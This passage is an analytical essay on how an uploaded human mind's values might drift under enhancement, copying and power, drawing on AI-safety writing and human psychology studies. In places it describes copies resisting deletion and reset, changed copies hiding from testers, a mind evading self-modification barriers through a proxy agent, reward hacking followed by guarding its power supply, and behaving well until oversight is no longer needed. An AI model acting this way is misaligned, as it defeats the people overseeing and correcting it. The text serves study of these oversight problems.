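Suppose the original Gandhi thinks he can safely take five pills and no more. When the buyer offers a sixth, the Gandhi who decides has only 95% of the original reluctance, so the prospect of becoming a killer bothers him a little less. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable losing another five points, the 95% Gandhi plans to stop at 90%, the 90% Gandhi plans to stop at 85%, and so on until no reluctance is left after 100 pills.

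That result depends on each Gandhi judging a pill by how far it moves him from his current values. He might instead weigh the money against the danger of each pill. Suppose the original Gandhi would put the danger of the sixth pill at $1.02 million, which is slightly too much for him to accept. The 95% Gandhi gives that danger 95% of the weight, or $969,000, so he accepts. If the original would have put it at $1.2 million, the 95% Gandhi would put it at $1.14 million and refuse. On this version, he keeps taking pills only if his concern shrinks faster than the danger grows.

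Some changes to an upload would be gradual enough for this. She would surely refuse to have her conscience removed all at once, but she might reduce her distress at other people's pain so that she can work longer, and reduce it again when a competitor does the same. Each adjustment would barely affect how she treats anyone, and it would let her keep up with her rivals in the race to upgrade that Dearnaley describes.

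### Selection among copies

Copying could spread ambition through a population just as it spreads a willingness to work for low wages in Hanson's example. Suppose that 1% of uploads are unusually ambitious and that each round of copying multiplies their numbers by a factor 10% larger than everyone else's. They would become the majority after 49 rounds and make up 99% of the population after 97.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects this pressure to be severe. If copying is cheap, employers will add workers until wages barely cover the cost of each worker's hardware. Copies of a modestly more productive worker can then outbid the others for computers, and those that lose cannot afford to keep running. If an edit makes uploads more productive but carries a small risk of insanity or changed values, those that refuse it may disappear. One country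 could not easily opt out, because rival economies might, in Shulman's view, double in size every few weeks.

Individual caution does not solve this problem. Even if every upload protected its values perfectly, as Omohundro predicts, the cautious ones could still make up a shrinking share of the population.

Shulman also describes a reason to change values on purpose. A selfish upload about to split into two copies would care about both, since both are its future selves, but each copy would care mainly about itself. The upload would prefer each copy to care about the other as much as itself, so it has reason to train or edit them to be less selfish than it is. This gap in the goal-preservation argument matters especially for people, because many of our goals are about ourselves. If an upload wants to live, each of its copies will want its own survival, which is a different goal for each copy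 in a way that making paperclips would not be.

### Drift or moral growth

Reflection is the hardest kind of change to judge, because we usually want people to reflect. If somebody had scanned a slaveholder in 1800 and fixed his values permanently, the upload would still be defending slavery today. In 50 calendar years, an upload running at 100 times human speed would experience 5,000 years, roughly as long as people have been writing. It would be odd, and a little worrying, if a mind could think about ethics for that long without changing its views.

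By definition, the earlier self would not have endorsed value drift, but she might object to a change only because she does not understand the reasons for it. One popular answer is that you should value what an idealised version of you would value after learning all the relevant facts and thinking everything through. Changes to an upload's values would then count as growth if they moved her closer to those idealised values. Carlsmith is drawn to this view but doubts that it can provide the authoritative standard people hope for.

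Carlsmith imagines another version of himself, with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This other self shows him its ideal world, which is full of light bouncing between tiny machines. It says that this is a bit like happiness, although probably not conscious, and that it cannot explain the appeal to him in his present state. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he does understand, but his other self warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. He has no way to tell whether his other self has discovered something precious or gone wrong.

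His more ordinary example is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who hears about the novel may regard it as brainwashing, but once she reads it she will regard it as insight. One possible test for brainwashing is whether the same method could have persuaded her of anything. This test could miss the novel, which might work only because of its particular content. It would also count people's attachment to whichever town they grow up in as brainwashing, though few of us would call it that.

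Somebody still has to choose the process of idealisation, and Carlsmith finds problems with every way of choosing it. Full information is attractive as a process that would suit everybody, but it mainly corrects mistakes about how to get what people already want, and they also have to decide which of their conflicting feelings to keep. An upload who chooses the process by her present attitudes may be relying on the ones that need correcting, while choosing it by her idealised attitudes would be circular, because she needs the process to find out what those are. Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self can settle what a person should value, and that people ultimately have to decide for themselves.

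The distinction between growth and drift matters less to everyone else than to the upload. If her far more powerful successor decides to replace humanity, humans are no better off because it reached that decision through honest reflection. An upload could become badly aligned while improving by her own standards, or accidentally drift into being kinder. The people who have to live with her can reasonably demand a veto over changes that endanger them without first working out what her ideal values are.

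### Goals that are easy to satisfy

A mind that can edit its goals might make them trivially easy. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that every designed superintelligence will eventually do this unless it sets off an evolutionary process first. His example is a program that solves a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles. It earns 100 points for putting the tiles in order and loses a point for every move, so from a position two moves away from the solution it can score at most 98. But if it can rewrite the scoring rule, it can give itself an infinite score without moving a tile, and then has no reason to do anything else. Menezes considers trying to protect the scoring rule futile, since a superintelligence could by definition find a way around the protection that no human designer had thought of.

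However, the program in his example scores the rewrite by the new rule, which is one of the mistakes that Everitt and colleagues identify. By the old rule the tiles are still out of order, so the rewrite scores nothing, and an agent that judged it by its present goals would solve the puzzle instead. Omohundro makes a similar point about chess. A program will keep playing if its goal is to win games, but it will change its win counter if its goal is a high number there.

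An upload would probably be somewhere between those two programs. People care about what is really happening, such as whether their friends are alive, but brains also respond to reward for its own sake, which is part of why people take drugs. Carlsmith supposes that people who spend time in machines that produce bliss come to regard that time as the highest good because their brains get such a strong reward from it. An upload could turn up the reward in her own network without a machine. In *Embracing competitive developments*, Koene (2011) argues for developing brain emulation, but he sees evidence that humans have already started modifying their own reward mechanisms, and he warns that a mind without a fixed purpose can fall into nihilism.

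Menezes expects evolved minds to behave differently. We evolved pain, hunger, loneliness and a desire for status because they helped our ancestors persist, and natural selection removes variants that stop trying to survive. He thinks a superintelligence under the same pressure would put its own persistence above everything and displace us. An upload inherits the evolved drives, but the pressure continues only if she has competitors. Uploads that edited themselves into permanent bliss would lose their hardware to rivals that still cared about surviving, though a single upload who had already beaten her rivals could do it without that risk. Menezes adds that his argument may fail if consciousness affects behaviour in ways that maximising a score cannot explain. This caveat matters more for uploads than for AI, because an upload is a copy of somebody conscious.

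A blissful upload could still be harmful. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that finds a bug and uses it to set its own utility permanently to the maximum. It then only has to stop anyone from changing it back. An upload in that position might spend all her time guarding her power supply, and if she were powerful enough, she could seriously harm anyone else who needed the electricity.

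### Saved versions and resets

The simplest safeguard is to save a copy of the upload before each change, so that somebody can restore it if the change goes wrong. Shulman describes a more thorough method, in which each copy works for a short time before its keepers delete it and start a fresh one from the same saved state, so its values have no time to drift. He suggests that billions of these copies, all with the same loyalties, could staff an army, police force and civil service, and could either protect a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent.

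However, a reset erases what the copy has learned. If a job takes years to master, the keepers will want to save a new version after the training, and that version will include any change in values along with the new skills. Each new version counts as another upgrade in the formula *p*^*n*. In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Robin Hanson adds that there may be no easy way to merge copies that have adapted to different tasks, so relying on a single saved mind could greatly reduce innovation. He also doubts that anyone can easily separate a large mind's values from the rest of it, which would make drift hard to detect. Frequent resets would also prevent moral growth as well as drift, so any fault in the saved version would be permanent.

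The copies also have to accept deletion. Shulman thinks some people would, either because they regard a nearly identical copy as a continuation of themselves or because they care more about a cause than about their own survival. But Omohundro argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that even agents with the same goals will usually want to preserve themselves, since each is more certain of its own commitment than of the others'. A copy that has developed a new value has another reason to resist, because the reset would erase that value. So the copies have to be reset before their values drift much, and it would be unwise to let them schedule their own resets.

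### Trials, reviewers and fixed limits

Shulman proposes that testers put copies in staged situations and watch the emulation software directly. An advantage over testing a person is that they can run the same scene thousands of times from the same starting point. A short trial would still miss changes that take decades to appear. With enough computing power, the testers could run a test copy a subjective century ahead of the upload they rely on, but they would have to guess what the upload will experience in that century. Testing also selects for concealment, because if the testers delete every copy that openly shows changed values, the changed copies that remain will be the ones that hid the change.

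Sotala mentions formal proof as another safeguard. The Gödel machine, a design that Everitt and colleagues discuss, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Using this method on an upload would first require writing down the upload's values precisely enough to prove theorems about them. Anyone who could do that could also give the same values to an AI, so uploading would lose its main advantage.

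Unenhanced people could review each upgrade, as could a running copy of the original upload. Suppose each upgrade has a 1% chance of damaging a value, and the reviewers catch and reject 90% of the damaging upgrades. The risk falls to about 0.1% per upgrade, and the value has a 90% chance of surviving 100 of them. But the reviewers stay the same while the upload improves, so they may eventually be unable to follow the upload's reasons, and an upload whose values have drifted may not want them to. If the reviewers catch 90% of the damage in the first 50 upgrades and none after that, the value's chance of surviving all 100 falls to about 58%.

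The reviewer could instead be the version just before the latest upgrade, which keeps the gap in ability small. This risks Gandhi's problem, since each of a hundred versions might approve a slightly worse successor. Comparing the newest version with the original would show how much she had changed in total, but the gap in ability would be at its widest. It seems sensible to do both, and to have the original check her conduct more than her arguments. Somebody far less intelligent can still see whether she keeps her promises and gives back power when asked, although a patient upload could behave well until she no longer needed to.

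Alexander's own remedy is for Gandhi to choose an arbitrary limit in advance and treat it as special. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. Or he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he ever takes a sixth. The 95% Gandhi will want to move the limit to 90%, but the friend can hold him to the old one because the friend has taken no pills.

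Omohundro's talk gives reasons to rely on a friend's oversight rather than an upload's oath not to modify herself. If a system's goals favour a change, it will treat any barrier to that change as a problem to solve. Even a system that felt sick at the thought of altering its own code could build another agent to do the forbidden thinking for it. To oversee an upload, the friend would need to control her hardware. That control would end once she got hardware of her own, so the most important limit to agree in advance is how powerful she may become.

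## Studies of people: values, brain changes, power and intelligence

Psychologists and neurologists have studied milder versions of what an enhanced upload would go through, though nobody can give a volunteer a century of extra experience in one year or power that no one else can check. They have followed adults for decades, examined patients whose brains changed through drugs or injury, and given students control over one another's pay. Their results give rough numbers for some of the ways values could drift. They also allow a partial test of a claim from an online forum that making humans more intelligent would multiply their sadism and wish for power.

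### How far adults' values move

Most research on adult values uses a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which sorts values into four families: self-transcendence (caring about other people and nature), self-enhancement (wanting success and power), openness to change, and conservation (wanting safety, order and tradition). Participants rate how much each value matters to them, then do so again some years later.

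People's answers to questions about their values change little over short periods. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and found that their priorities were highly stable, except that women's conservation values became less stable after the age of 50. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart, and found that the more important a value was to someone, the less it tended to change. If uploads are similar, the values most important to them should change least, which is reassuring only if those values are good.

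Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, followed 270 people in their twenties for eight years. They calculated the correlation between people's scores at different times, which is 1 if everybody keeps the same position relative to everybody else and 0 if the early scores don't help predict the later ones. The correlation averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. It would still be 1 if everybody became more selfish by the same amount, so this measure can't detect that kind of drift.

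Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used two much longer German surveys. One followed 1,209 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers from 1999 to 2017, and the other 19,566 people from the general population from 1990 to 2016. All four families of values kept changing until about age 40. On average, people came to care more about others and about stability, and less about success and power.

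That is mostly the direction we would want an upload to drift in, but she might not. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, a 12-year Dutch study, lists Schwartz's three suggested causes of value change in adults: upheavals such as wars and pandemics, physical decline, and life events such as parenthood and retirement. An upload would not decline physically unless somebody simulated the decline, and she might never retire. The wish for power may also be less stable than other values. Smallenbroek and colleagues cite an Australian study in which people's scores for power had a correlation of only 0.26 with their scores two years later, compared with 0.58 for self-direction.

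Long studies are scarce. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only two earlier projects that took a lifespan approach to adult values. At 100 times human speed, an upload would live through the 26 years of the longer German survey in about three months, so any forecast has to go far beyond the data. Suppose that the values of a group of uploads shift every four years as much as those of Vecchione's participants did in the second half of that study, and that each shift is independent of the earlier ones. After a century, the correlation with their original values would be

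0.77^25 ≈ 0.001,

so knowing what they valued at the time of the scan would be useless. However, people also answer questionnaires inconsistently, which looks like change when there is none. If the answers are only 80% reliable, the true correlation over four years is 0.77 / 0.8, or about 0.96, and after a century it is still about 0.38. It would be higher again if people tend to return to a settled core of values. Three-year studies can't tell us which of these is right.

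### Drugs that change what people want

Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that produce dopamine, a neurotransmitter involved in both movement and reward. Doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors, to help patients move, but some patients start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Someone enhancing an uploaded mind might similarly adjust one setting and change another by accident.

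Weintraub and colleagues (2010) interviewed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada and found at least one impulse control disorder in 17.1% of those taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9% of the rest. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* notes that a manufacturer supported the study and that the researchers chose patients at random from those visiting specialist clinics. In *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020) found a similar gap among 470 patients in Luxembourg, with rates of 15.4% and 6.9%. If the drugs caused the whole difference, they would account for one extra case in every ten to twelve patients who take them.

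The drugs were not randomly assigned in these studies, so patients who took agonists may have differed in other ways. But two findings suggest that the drugs are responsible. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, which compared 613 Spanish patients with 179 people without the disease, found that the risk rose with the dose of agonist. *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found that most of the behaviours were less common among patients who had stopped taking agonists than among those still on them. About 45% of the patients in that survey reported at least one such behaviour, far more than in the other studies, partly because it also counted excessive hobbies and overuse of medication. *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson’s disease* (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026), a non-systematic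 review, cites a later analysis that also found a high rate among patients on these drugs.

It is less clear that the patients' values changed. A man who gambles away his savings and hates himself for it has a new craving, but his values have not changed if he still cares about the same things as before. The gambling does the same harm to his family whether or not his values have changed.

A selection panel might hope to screen out candidates who are prone to this. In the Spanish study, patients with these disorders were more likely to have had an impulsive personality before they fell ill. But Marín-Lahoz, Pagonabarraga and colleagues (2018), in *Parkinson's Disease*, tested outpatients who had no known disorder beforehand and concluded that impulsivity makes these disorders worse but does not cause them. If they are right, a panel could reject every impulsive candidate and still pick someone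 who reacts badly to a change in her reward system.

### Damage that changes moral judgement

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, is involved in emotion. Koenigs and colleagues (2007) gave moral dilemmas to six patients with damage there on both sides of the brain, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. The six patients answered most questions much as the others did, but they were more likely to approve of doing something horrible to one person to save several. One such dilemma was whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers would not find a group of hiding villagers.

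Six patients is a small sample, but *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* lists two other studies of patients with the same result. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of this research, such patients also decide faster in these dilemmas and show a weaker bodily response, measured by how well their skin conducts electricity. They tend to judge an act by its outcome and overlook the person's intention, so they misjudge accidents and failed attempts to cause harm.

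People disagree about whether approving of one death to save five is a mistake. *Cold or calculating?* explains that utilitarians, who judge acts by their overall consequences, say they reach such answers by thinking past a gut reaction, while their critics suspect a lack of feeling. For the patients, a lack of feeling seems the better explanation, since brain damage had not improved their reasoning. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites similar answers from people with other frontal injuries and with a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes, and attributes these answers to weaker empathy for the victim. An upload who dulled her own distress so that she could work longer might change in the same way. She would still know the moral rules but would find it easier to sacrifice someone to save more people.

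Damage elsewhere in the brain can push moral judgement the other way. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave the same kind of dilemma to patients with damage to the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories. These patients were less likely than healthy people to approve of harming one person to save several, and they showed stronger emotional arousal. An engineer who wanted to improve an upload's memory might well begin with the hippocampus, without expecting to alter the upload's ethics. Nobody knows, though, whether enhancing the hippocampus would have the opposite effect from damaging it, the same effect or none.

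All these studies measure what patients say about imaginary cases. Evidence about actual behaviour is more worrying when the injury comes early. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that damage to the ventromedial region before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it. An upload scanned as an adult would already have had a moral upbringing, which may protect her somewhat, but adults with such damage can also become indifferent to victims.

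### The dispute over deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send regular pulses into a chosen part of the brain, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. Doctors can later adjust the pulses or switch them off, so the treatment is about as close as medicine comes to editing a brain while it is working.

Researchers disagree about whether deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes personality. In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018), Gilbert and colleagues argue that ethicists have treated such changes as established, although the first-hand evidence is thin and relies heavily on a few cases. The disease, the surgery, reduced medication and the shock of sudden recovery could all make someone seem different. Lewis and colleagues (2015) found that about a fifth of 27 patients thought their personality had changed, while more than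 two-fifths of the caregivers surveyed thought so. The sample is small and the caregivers may have been wrong. But if they noticed real changes that the patients missed, an upload should not be the only judge of whether an upgrade has changed her.

A Dutch case from 2004 raises a harder problem for the idea of letting the original self decide. Brain stimulation allowed a 62-year-old man to move but made him manic, and his doctors could not find a setting that avoided both problems. With the stimulation off, he was lucid but bedridden. When his doctors asked him in that state what he wanted, he chose to have it switched on and live in a psychiatric hospital. His unaltered self agreed to be altered because the stimulation also let him move. An upload's original might likewise accept a change in its mind if the upgrade were attractive enough, but there would be no equivalent for a superintelligence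 of the hospital that made the man's choice safe for other people.

### Control over other people's money

Researchers testing whether power corrupts have to assign power at random, because people who rise to power in ordinary life may already have been selfish. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this with 478 students at a Swiss business school. They made 162 of the students leaders, and each leader chose how to divide real money with anonymous followers in the same room.

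By default, a leader received 220 points and each follower 190. A leader with one follower could give up 10 points to raise the follower's pay by 20, or gain 50 by cutting it by 60. For leaders with three followers, taking the 50 points cost each follower 20. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which paid them an extra 150 and cost the followers 180 in total. In every selfish option, followers lost more in total than the leader gained.

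Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later repeated this design with 149 leaders at another European university (*Does power corrupt the mind?*). The table shows the share of leaders who chose a selfish option. The Swiss figures are estimates from a statistical model, and the others come from the raw counts.

| Leader's position | 162 Swiss leaders | 149 leaders in the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
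| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

The extra option made leaders more selfish in both experiments, but having extra followers did so only in Switzerland. The effect of the extra option was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues added back leaders from sessions they had excluded as too small to guarantee anonymity. They suggest that leaders may behave better when they can tell who their followers are. Their analysis also scored the generous division as more selfish than the default, so the raw counts are easier to trust than their statistics.

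Bendahan and colleagues ran a second experiment to see whether leaders would break a rule they had endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, 270 students voted on what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the selfish option. Then 168 leaders made 15 decisions each. After five rounds, 72 of them received two more followers, and after ten they could also choose the very selfish option. Among the leaders who had not endorsed selfishness, 47% of those whose power stayed low made no selfish choice in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power.

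Leaders who scored higher for honesty on a personality test were less selfish at first, but they too became more selfish as their power grew. Selfishness rose most steeply in leaders with high testosterone, although the study measured the hormone without changing it, so something else about those leaders could be responsible. For an upload, somebody would have to choose how much testosterone to simulate, because a scanned brain has no glands attached.

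### Whether power changes people or only tempts them

Bendahan and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. A leader gains *l* for each unit she takes. Once she goes beyond what her group considers acceptable, each further unit also costs her *θ* in guilt. She breaks the rule when

*l* > *θ*,

and the researchers assume that power lowers *θ*. On this account, power wears down a conscience.

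A leader whose conscience never changes could behave the same way. Suppose breaking the rule always makes her feel the same amount of guilt, which she would give up 100 points to avoid. She would refuse to break the rule for 50 points but would break it for 150. Having more followers could also make her more willing to break it, because the harm to each of them falls from 60 points to 20, as Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge. If this explanation is right, examiners could in principle find out how large a gain would lead a candidate for uploading to break a rule, but an enhanced upload would face far larger temptations than they could offer.

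Some evidence suggests that power makes good people better. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, DeCelles and colleagues found in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012) that people who felt powerful tended to be more selfish if being moral was a weak part of their identity, and less selfish if it was a strong part. Sturm and Antonakis's review, *Interpersonal Power* (2013), also concludes that power's effects are not always bad and may depend on the person. If this pattern were reliable, it would greatly help a selection panel. However, Bendahan and colleagues looked for a similar protective effect of honesty and did not find one. The two results could both be correct, because honesty and moral identity are different traits, and Bendahan and colleagues studied real control over money while DeCelles and colleagues studied feelings of power.

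Other findings about power have not replicated well. In a well-known 2006 experiment, people who remembered having power were more likely to draw a letter E on their foreheads so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people neglect other points of view. Bendahan and colleagues cite the experiment among their reasons to expect corruption. But a large replication project found no evidence of the effect, according to FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, part of an atlas of repeated studies. The atlas also records a failed replication of a study on power and inaction.

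The evidence is more mixed on two kinds of power that an enhanced upload might have together, influence over others and freedom from their influence. A 2009 experiment with 113 people found that both made people bolder in pursuing what they wanted but had opposite effects on stereotyping. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* repeated the experiment with 295 people and did not find the effect on boldness. People with influence over others still stereotyped less than people who were only free from others' influence, but neither group differed significantly from people with neither kind of power. Failed replications are also common outside research on power. Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of research, cites a 2026 paper by Tyner and colleagues in which only about half of the original significant findings replicated.

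The experiments with real money are better evidence than the ones that ask people to remember feeling powerful, because participants can less easily guess what the researchers hope to see. They support the conclusion that many ordinary people take more when they could gain more and no one can stop them. It is much less certain that holding power changes what people care about.

### Intelligence and co-operation

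There is some evidence that clever people co-operate more, so greater intelligence might make an upload kinder. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos split participants into higher and lower scorers on a reasoning test. Within each group, people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they co-operate but each can do better in the short run by cheating. Both groups co-operated at similar rates at first, but over time the higher scorers came to co-operate almost always, while co-operation among the lower scorers declined.

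When the researchers made each game likely to end sooner, so that a good reputation mattered less, the difference in co-operation between higher and lower scorers disappeared. The higher scorers were therefore not co-operating out of habit or kindness alone. Intelligence seems mainly to have helped people see when cheating would hurt them later.

A small calculation shows why this matters for uploads. Suppose two players earn 3 points each per round if both co-operate and 1 each if both cheat. Someone who cheats a co-operator earns 5, but the victim never co-operates again. If *δ* is the chance that the game continues for another round, co-operating pays at least as well as cheating when

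*δ* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

If the victim cannot retaliate and must keep co-operating, cheating earns 5 points in every round and co-operating earns 3, so no value of *δ* makes co-operation worthwhile for a selfish player. An intelligent upload would understand this, so her intelligence gives her a reason to treat humans well only while she depends on their computers.

Bendahan and colleagues also gave their leaders an intelligence test, because countries with higher average intelligence tend to have less corruption. They list extraversion, conscientiousness and youth, but not intelligence, among the traits associated with a growing number of selfish choices. The study gives no sign that the more intelligent leaders were safer or more dangerous, but the test served only as a control, and students at one business school probably do not differ enough in intelligence to show much of an effect.

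### Would enhancement multiply sadism?

A forum exchange about genetically enhanced children raised an argument that applies equally to uploads. One commenter held that sadism and the will to power are part of almost every human mind, and that multiplying them would be worse than building an AI that kills everyone for our atoms. The commenter argued that AI companies at least try to select for benevolence, while evolution has left humans with harmful traits. In the commenter's view, making enhancement safe would require raising every enhanced person's empathy by at least five standard deviations and lowering their sadism by ten. Another participant replied that humans do not seem to become more sadistic as they get smarter and have more options.

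Ordinary people can be cruel for fun. In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) asked 71 participants to choose between killing bugs in a grinder, helping someone else kill them, cleaning dirty toilets and putting a hand in ice water. Unknown to the participants, the grinder did not harm the bugs. Nineteen people chose to kill the bugs themselves, and they had the highest average score on a sadism questionnaire. In a second experiment, participants could blast an innocent opponent with loud noise. Several unpleasant traits predicted blasting the opponent when it was easy, but only people who scored high on sadism were willing to do a boring task first for the chance.

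These studies are small, their participants were students, and some may have chosen to kill bugs mainly to avoid cleaning a toilet. They show that a taste for cruelty exists outside prisons and that its strength varies between people, but not that almost everyone has it. A panel could therefore look for people with very little of it, though nobody would meet the commenter's standard. If empathy follows a normal curve, about one person in 3.5 million is five standard deviations above average, and probably no human has ever been ten standard deviations below average in sadism.

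The evidence favours the view that cruelty does not grow with intelligence. O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) combined 48 samples and found no consistent relation between general mental ability and psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate people coldly. They did not cover sadism, but it overlaps with those traits. If intelligence multiplied such traits, the cleverest people should already be noticeably nastier than everyone else. However, these findings are a limited guide to what would happen if one person became much cleverer, because the clever people in these samples grew up that way.

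The reply's point about having more options is weaker. When Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders more options, the leaders acted more selfishly. The results don't show sadism, because every harmful choice in the game also paid the leader, and greed is enough to explain them. An experiment on cruelty would need an option that harms the followers without benefiting the leader.

Part of the commenter's argument holds even if intelligence leaves sadism unchanged. Someone who enjoys tormenting people can usually torment only a few before the victims leave or call the police. Enhancement could let someone with the same mild taste torment far more. An upgrade could also strengthen the taste itself without raising intelligence. The Parkinson's drugs strengthened appetites by acting on the brain's reward system, and an enhancer who wanted a more motivated upload might adjust the same system. So the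 dangerous upgrades may be those that alter pleasure and drive, and an upload's keepers could test for these changes separately from intelligence.

### Within the human range

Everyone in these studies had a human brain in a human body, got tired and hungry, and grew older. Even the most intelligent were only somewhat more intelligent than the rest. A relation that holds between IQs of 90 and 130 might disappear or reverse above that range. We also have no data on how a person's sympathy for others changes when she thinks a million times faster than they do.

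Other people also restrained the subjects of these studies. When a Parkinson's patient began to gamble, a relative could call the clinic and a doctor could lower the dose. The student leaders could take only the amounts the experimenters had listed, and no one earned more than about $98 in the second Swiss experiment. Afterwards they returned to class with the people they had short-changed. Even an absolute ruler needs soldiers who will obey him, but an enhanced upload could staff an army with copies of herself.

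The leaders were anonymous and nobody could punish them for their choices, so in that respect they had more freedom than most people in power. Even so, 13 of the 67 who gained power after rejecting selfishness never took the selfish option in the last ten rounds. But they were turning down only a few dollars at a time, for less than a day.

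## Scenarios of mass suffering caused or endured by uploads

In an anthropomorphic suffering scenario, many minds suffer because whoever holds power has human motives, such as cruelty, revenge or the wish to dominate. Critics often object that such stories about AI attribute human feelings to something that is not human. Humans probably feel spite because a reputation for hitting back protected their ancestors. An AI built to make paperclips has no such ancestors, so it has a reason to remove a person who gets in its way but gains nothing by taking revenge on him.

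That reply doesn't work for uploads, because an upload copies a brain that evolution shaped. If the original person could hold a grudge, the copy can too.

An upload could be spiteful from the start, whereas an AI would have to acquire spite somehow. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) suggests that traits such as sadism evolved because they helped some people in some situations, and that an AI could develop similar behaviour if it proved useful during training. AI trained on human writing can also adopt malicious personas.

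*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) observes that humans evolved empathy for reasons that may not apply to a superintelligence with no rivals. An AI could therefore lack pity, just as it could lack spite, while an upload would probably have some of both.

A spiteful upload that wants revenge or obedient subjects needs its victims alive. An indifferent AI has little reason to keep people alive, because they occupy land and use energy that it could put to other uses, and it gains nothing from their pain.

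Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk as suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. If somebody tortured 1,000 copies of an upload at 100 times human speed, the copies would together experience 100,000 years of torture in each calendar year. It would take 80,000 such groups to match the experience of eight billion living people over a year. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a trillion of those suffered, there would be ten trillion victims, more than a thousand times the present human population. So a cruel upload would probably need far more computing power than exists today, and perhaps to expand into space, to cause an s-risk.

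### Punishment, revenge and the wish to dominate

Many people who would never hurt an innocent person believe that the guilty should suffer. Sotala and Gloor note that some Roman gladiators were convicted criminals and that harsh attitudes to criminals are still widespread. They imagine a civilisation that keeps its criminals alive indefinitely to go on torturing them. In a reader's comment on Econlib (2016), a religious group obtains a copy of somebody it considers a sinner and puts the copy in a simulated world of endless torture. The members of such a group might not enjoy this. But conscience, which was supposed to be an upload's main advantage over an AI, will not stop them if they believe they are doing justice.

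Althaus and Baumann accept that fanatical ideologies have plausibly done more to shape history than the personalities of leaders. They still think personality matters, because Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did much less harm. Since ideology matters too, a panel choosing whom to upload would need to do more than reject sadists, because a gentle person who sincerely believes in eternal punishment would pass any test for cruelty.

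Revenge would be a particular danger if people had enslaved an upload or edited it against its will. Human revenge usually ends when the victim dies, if not sooner, but a powerful upload could scan the people it hated and punish copies of them for as long as it liked. Its anger might fade with time, as most people's does, but an upload that thought much faster than humans could do great harm before we noticed any time passing.

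The wish to dominate need not cause much pain. A ruler who wants obedience and admiration can get both from subjects who live fairly comfortably, and may turn to cruelty only when they resist. Even permanent rule of this kind would be an s-risk only if the ruler kept huge numbers of people in terror or misery.

### Malevolent people with permanent power

Althaus and Baumann call people malevolent if they strongly show at least some of four traits: narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism. They think Hitler, Mao and Stalin qualify. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler ordered a film of the slow hangings of men who had plotted to kill him, and his minister Albert Speer said he watched it again and again.

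Death ended the rule of Hitler and Stalin. Althaus and Baumann ask what would happen if someone like them could become immortal by uploading himself, and also had an AI that reliably did what he wanted. Nobody would be left to restrain his sadism. The AI's obedience makes the outcome worse in this scenario, because an AI with its own goals might at least have removed him.

Althaus and Baumann admit that the historical evidence linking leaders' personalities to atrocities is thin. Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who caused great harm, which would make the link seem stronger than it is. Political instability could also explain both why cruel people gain power and why so many people die.

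Another reason for doubt is that few people are this cruel. Studies of everyday sadism find a mild taste for cruelty among ordinary students, but Althaus and Baumann think only a few individuals would enjoy watching torture. As an illustration, we can assume that one person in 100,000 would torture on a vast scale if nothing could stop them, though this figure is invented. A lottery to choose the first superintelligent upload would then have a 0.001% chance of picking such a person. Malevolent people may seek power more than others do, and if this made them 100 times more likely to end up in control, the chance would be about 0.1%.

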